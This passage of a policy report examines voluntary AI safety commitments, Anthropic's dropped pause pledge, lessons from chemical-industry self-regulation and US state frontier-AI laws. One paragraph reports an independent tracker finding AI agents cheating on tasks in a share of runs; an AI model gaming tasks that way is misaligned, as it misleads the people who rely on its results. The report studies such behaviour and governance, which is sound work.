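| Meta | D | D+ |
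| Z.ai | D | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

These grades partly reflect the reviewers' priorities. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one reviewer, Stuart Russell, signed it. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they wished. A company that promised little and kept its word would still get a poor grade, so the index is a better guide to how cautious companies are overall than to whether they keep their promises.

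The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this happened as their models became more powerful, which is when such pledges would start to matter.

Newer tests measure how models behave instead of what companies publish. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the tracker found large differences between models, with open-weight ones doing worst. In Gray Swan's tests of cheating on tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 63 per cent, a difference that a single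 grade for Google would hide.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its promise had been among the clearest. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, the same day as the Pentagon's ultimatum over military use (Anthropic, 2026).

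Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with provisions for outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. The risk reports are due every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Outsiders may learn more about Anthropic's models than before, but the policy no longer has a rule that would require the company to pause.

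Anthropic said it had hoped the industry would come to agree on the risks, but this had not happened. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports the company's argument that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Firstpost reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the head of Google DeepMind had recently expressed similar doubts about slowing down alone.

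Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes their reaction in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and says some now consider all such promises from AI companies worthless. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained of a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing and explaining the change. Stelling and colleagues had found that other companies weakened their policies without clear justification, and Anthropic had said from the start that it would update its policy regularly. Anthropic may also be right that a pause by one company would achieve little.

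But the critics have the better argument about whether anyone could rely on the promise. Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and a promise to pause is only needed when a company would otherwise be tempted to continue. The company had also signed the Seoul commitments, which make no exception for a developer whose rivals carry on. (They do let each company set its own thresholds, so a company can avoid a breach by moving them.)

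By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both said they supported having the option of a pause, but neither offered to pause first. Both said that several leading companies, including Chinese ones, would have to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic slowed down alone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, but continued smaller-scale research.

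The delay is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never accept a commercial cost for safety unless its rivals did too. It also weakens the company's argument from February, since a short pause was possible. But the delay is a much smaller step than the old policy could have required. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Because the delay is voluntary, Anthropic can also end it at any time, even if the safeguards aren't ready.

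### How to write a promise that people can check

Wang and colleagues make three recommendations for future commitments, and the events since 2024 mostly support them.

They want each promise to state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. "Protect children" fails this test. The Seoul promise to publish a policy passes, but the promise to set thresholds does not, because nobody specified how exact the thresholds had to be.

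They also recommend tailoring promises to each company, or at least to its role. The White House did this in 2024 with commitments against sexual images made without consent, which gave Meta and Microsoft different tasks to suit the services they run.

Finally, they want companies to report regularly on what they have done about each promise, in enough detail for the public to verify it. Anthropic already has a web page that matches its actions to its promises. But a company's own account needs evidence to support it. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models, but Wang and colleagues had already counted those details under public reporting. Salesforce cited a scheme that rewards people for finding security flaws, without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

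## Do voluntary measures support regulation or take its place?

Even a promise that a company keeps can leave the public worse off if it persuades legislators to drop a stricter law. Older evidence, mostly on pollution, suggests that companies make voluntary improvements when they fear regulation, and that even modest improvements can reduce demand for regulation. In AI, company promises seem to have made some laws easier to pass. California, New York and Illinois now require the largest developers to publish safety policies, which many had already promised to do. But companies have also offered voluntary arrangements in place of state laws, and some federal proposals would override those laws.

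### Two meanings of "complement"

People who say that voluntary measures complement regulation may mean that these measures make a law work better. For example, a developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities can comply as soon as the law takes effect, and the regulator can learn from its tests. Or they may mean that voluntary measures make a law more likely to pass, because legislators can copy a practice that companies have already tried.

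A voluntary commitment can make a law work better but also make it less likely to pass. The hypothetical example below shows when the commitment is still worth having. The numbers measure how much harm each combination of commitment and law prevents.

| | No law | Law |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 0 | 10 |
| Promise | 3 | 12 |

The promise adds 3 in the column without a law but only 2 in the column with one, because the law already requires part of what the company promised.

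Now suppose that the law has a 60 per cent chance of passing if companies promise nothing. The expected reduction in harm is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If companies make the promise, the law's chance of passing becomes p, and the expected reduction is 12p + 3(1 − p), or 9p + 3. This is more than 6 when p is above one third, so the promise is worth having unless it cuts the law's chance of passing from 60 per cent to below one third.

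The result depends on how likely the law was to begin with.

| Chance of a law without the promise | Expected reduction without the promise | The promise helps if the law's chance stays above |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0% |
| 60% | 6 | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 67% |

If a law was unlikely anyway, the promise can hardly do any damage. It is riskiest when a law is about to pass.

A promise can also delay or weaken a law. Suppose a law that starts immediately prevents 50 units of harm over five years. If a promise delays the law by one year, the promise alone prevents 3 units in the first year and the two together prevent 12 in each of the next four, for a slightly better total of 51. With a two-year delay, the total falls to 42. Now suppose the law's chance of passing stays at 60 per cent but legislators, reassured by the promise, write a weaker version, so that law and promise together prevent only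 7 units a year. The expected reduction is then 5.4 units a year, less than the 6 expected without a promise.

Nobody knows how much a voluntary commitment on AI safety achieves by itself, or whether it affects the chance of a law. Research on other industries gives some idea of both.

### What the chemical industry's promise achieved

In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one plant hurt the reputation of them all. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

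Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified which processes companies should have but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it could do so by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association did not require outside checks and had not expelled any company for failing to follow the codes.

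In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of the same size and type would normally emit. They counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than this estimate.

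Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, which fits the worry that a company may join a programme to hide a poor record among better ones. Neither of King and Lenox's analyses found that members improved faster than non-members. In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That stricter method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, so its result is not strong evidence that membership made no difference.

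The chemical industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and it improved faster after 1990. Almost all of that acceleration came from companies that had not joined Responsible Care. One possible explanation is that the programme drew campaigners' attention to those companies. If so, it did reduce pollution, but not by changing its members.

The American nuclear industry had more success with a similar idea. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that ran reactors set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest this programme worked because companies knew the regulator could act. The programme also involved fewer companies, which competed less with one another, so the threat of punishment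 may not explain all the difference.

In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King lists what effective programmes have in common. Campaign groups or the threat of regulation put pressure on members, an impartial party checks compliance, and members have a way to agree on new rules. The White House voluntary commitments of 2023 came with some threat of regulation but no impartial checks. The Frontier Model Forum gives its members a place to agree on new practices but does not audit them after they join.

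King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made factories report their toxic emissions. AI researchers have nothing comparable.

### How companies head off a law

An official of an American appliance makers' association once said that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) quote this remark in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* and analyse the strategy with a mathematical model.

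In the model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see what the companies have done and decide whether to campaign for a law. Campaigning is expensive, because consumers must inform themselves, organise and lobby. If they campaign, the companies lobby against them and the government sets a standard between what the two sides want. Finally, the companies make and sell their products under whatever rules apply.

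Suppose that a law would be worth 10 to consumers but would cost them 4 to win, leaving them 6 better off. If the companies voluntarily offer an improvement worth 7, consumers have no reason to campaign. The companies avoid the stricter law, and both sides save the cost of a fight. (These numbers are simplified. In the full model, a voluntary improvement also changes how hard each side would lobby.)

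Companies use voluntary measures to forestall a law when the cost to consumers of campaigning for one is moderate. If the cost is very high, consumers will never campaign, so companies have no reason to offer anything. If it is very low, satisfying consumers may cost companies more than fighting them. Companies find it easier to forestall a law if they can agree on a common standard, because otherwise each is tempted to leave the expense to its rivals.

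Maxwell and colleagues find that, under certain conditions, forestalling a law leaves both sides better off than a political fight would have. This is the best theoretical defence of voluntary measures that replace a law. But the model assumes that companies cannot reverse their improvements, for example because they have built the cleaner process into the factory. An AI company can withdraw a promise with a blog post, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. By then, the campaigners who might have won a law in 2023 may have moved on. The model also assumes that consumers know how much companies have improved, whereas outsiders do not know how well most AI companies protect their model weights. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* also notes that any benefit from replacing a law depends on companies making a genuine effort.

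Maxwell and colleagues also tested whether the threat of regulation makes companies clean up. They studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release the government did not regulate at the time. Factories cut their total releases of these chemicals by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to two large conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. Pollution might affect how many people join such groups, so the researchers statistically predicted membership from other factors, such as education and voting.

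This is good evidence that pressure leads companies to act, but it does not show that their actions prevented any laws. Conservation groups can also pressure companies directly, for instance by organising a boycott, without asking for a law. Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* models how the two kinds of pressure can interact. Activists boycott a company to make it regulate itself if there is no regulator. If there is one, the company regulates itself to keep the regulator from stepping in, and activists boycott it to bring the regulator in.

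The chemical data also show how a law can strengthen voluntary action. When the government first published factories' toxic releases in June 1989, the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value in a day, according to research that Maxwell and colleagues cite. The companies whose share prices fell most then cut their emissions more than others in their industries, although the law required them only to report their releases.

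### Do promises reduce demand for a law?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested forestalling more directly. They ran experiments on how American voters, environmental activists and government officials respond when companies adopt voluntary environmental programmes. They recruited the activists through Audubon, a bird conservation group. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want strict government regulation.

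The results for activists and officials matter most, because activists organise campaigns and officials help to make policy. If the programmes had satisfied only uninformed voters, the effect on laws might have been small. But the experiments measured what people wanted after they learned about a programme, and in real politics opponents would also tell them about its weaknesses.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, which has rarely happened in AI. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, and only six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. Incomplete participation makes it easier for campaigners to argue that a law is still necessary.

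*Greenwashing and Public Demand for Government Regulation* explains why a whole industry might prefer weak promises. If all companies adopt the same shallow measures, the measures protect them all from political pressure without giving any of them an advantage. But the public may turn against the companies if somebody exposes the measures as shallow. AI companies may already have this problem, since the September 2026 poll showed widespread public worry after three years of promises, though people might have worried even more without them.

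### Promises with a law behind them

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep a promise to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a history of breaking the law were much less likely to keep their promises.

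The finding about threats seems to conflict with that of Maxwell and colleagues, who found that fear of regulation makes companies improve. But they studied the general prospect of new laws, while Short and Toffel studied explicit threats of sanctions. A company that signs a promise to escape punishment may lose interest once the danger has passed. This gives governments a reason to keep inspecting companies after they sign, and not to rely on promises from the companies with the worst records, which are often the ones that most need to change.

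In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a way to combine company promises with legal force. Under what they call enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules. A regulator approves them or sends them back for improvement, and the company's compliance staff monitor whether it follows them. If the company breaks its rules, the state can punish it as it would for breaking any other law.

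Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies know their own operations better than a regulator does and can update their rules more quickly. They also expect managers to take rules more seriously if they helped to write them. One objection is that a company will write rules that are easy to follow. The regulator is supposed to reject weak rules, so it needs the expertise to recognise them, the independence to refuse them and enough staff to read every company's rules. Reading them all is more practical for a dozen frontier developers than for thousands of factories.

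Schuett and colleagues recommend something similar for frontier AI. Governments would first legally require developers to follow broad safety principles, let them work out many of the details, and have regulators and outside experts supervise them closely. As regulators learned more, they would replace some of the principles with specific rules. The proposal rests on seven assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. Schuett and colleagues accept that if these assumptions are wrong, governments may need more specific rules from the start.

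### Three state laws

Several American states have turned parts of the companies' promises into law.

| Law | Takes effect | Some of its main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety policy; report critical safety incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety policy; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
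| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Publish a safety policy; have an independent audit every year from 2028 |

According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, most of the duties in California apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in President Biden's revoked order. New York uses the same revenue figure. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

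SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. If a developer does not, California's attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their policies.

California's SB 53 is close to enforced self-regulation, but the state does not approve companies' policies. The law lists subjects that a policy must cover, such as how the company identifies dangerous abilities and secures its model weights, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk. A company can change its policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did not prevent the change.

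Making promises enforceable could encourage companies to promise less. A developer that says it will stop training a model under certain conditions can now face a penalty for continuing, while one that says it "may consider" stopping runs little risk of one. A state could prevent this by setting minimum standards or approving each policy. Illinois's audits should help to reveal whether a company follows its policy, but they will do less to strengthen a weak one.

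### Would these laws have passed without the promises?

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter than SB 53. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, argued that SB 1047 only required large developers to do the safety testing they had already promised. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

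Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, and its passage is the best evidence in AI that voluntary commitments can make a law more likely. By then, about a dozen companies had published safety policies, many because they had promised to in Seoul. Legislators could therefore require a practice that already existed, and most of the companies affected had less to lose than under SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, arguing that developers might otherwise cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Without the voluntary policies, California might still have passed a law, but probably later and after more opposition.

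The voluntary commitments may also have weakened the law. California's SB 53 contains no audit requirement, shutdown requirement or general duty of care. It mainly requires developers to publish and follow a policy, which the leading developers said they were already doing. New York then changed its law to resemble California's, cutting the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million in the version the legislature passed to $1 million.

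But these changes had other causes besides the promises. Technology companies, investors and several members of Congress lobbied against SB 1047, and they would probably have done so without any voluntary policies. Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. The voluntary policies helped if the realistic alternative to SB 53 was another veto, but did harm if it was a stricter bill that Newsom would have signed. His veto of SB 1047 suggests that another veto was more likely.

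The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 probably did little to prevent a law. Congress had already failed for years to pass a general privacy law, which had wider support than AI regulation, so an AI law was unlikely whatever the companies promised. Biden also imposed reporting duties through Executive Order 14110 three months after the companies signed, so the commitments did not stop the White House from going further.

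The risk was much greater in Europe, where a binding law was close when three governments proposed in November 2023 to replace its rules for foundation models with codes of conduct. In the invented example, this would mean exchanging a likely 10 for a certain 3. The proposal failed, and a voluntary code now helps developers comply with the law.

Britain may be the clearest case of voluntary cooperation delaying a law, though the evidence is indirect. Labour has not introduced the bill it promised in 2024, and meanwhile the leading developers have let the government's institute test their models. If the developers had refused, ministers would have had to compel them or go without early access. But ministers also worry about driving investment away and want international agreement first, so they might have delayed the bill anyway.

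Wang and colleagues say governments can gain by starting with promises, because companies can try different ways of meeting the same goal and can use one approach in several countries whose laws differ. They also warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Legislators can write a better law if they know which practices companies have tried and how well those worked, but may feel less need to write one if they know only that companies have promised something.

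### The dispute over federal override

Some companies have openly proposed voluntary measures as a replacement for state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI suggested a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would give participating AI companies relief from state AI rules. That August, while California was considering SB 53, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California did not adopt this as a general rule, though SB 53 lets the state accept some equivalent federal incident reports.

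Congress can override state laws, and several proposals would have it do so. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill set no federal safety standard to replace them, so developers would have been bound only by their own promises. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stopped them.

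More recent proposals combine an override of state laws with federal duties. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

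Supporters of a federal override of state laws argue that a developer cannot reasonably build a different model for each state. They also point out that the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons scientists, which a state attorney general lacks. These are good arguments for a federal law, but they are less persuasive as arguments for cancelling existing state laws, because those laws are similar and a company can comply with all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours will easily meet California's 15-day limit.

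The state laws could conflict more in future. For example, one state might require developers to publish test results that another wants them to keep secret. Congress could override only the rules that conflict. It could also make the federal law a floor, which would let states add stricter duties, rather than a ceiling, which would forbid them. A ceiling might still be worth accepting if the federal law had strong duties and a capable regulator. But states could then no longer correct the federal law's weaknesses, and they were the first to make published safety policies compulsory in the US.
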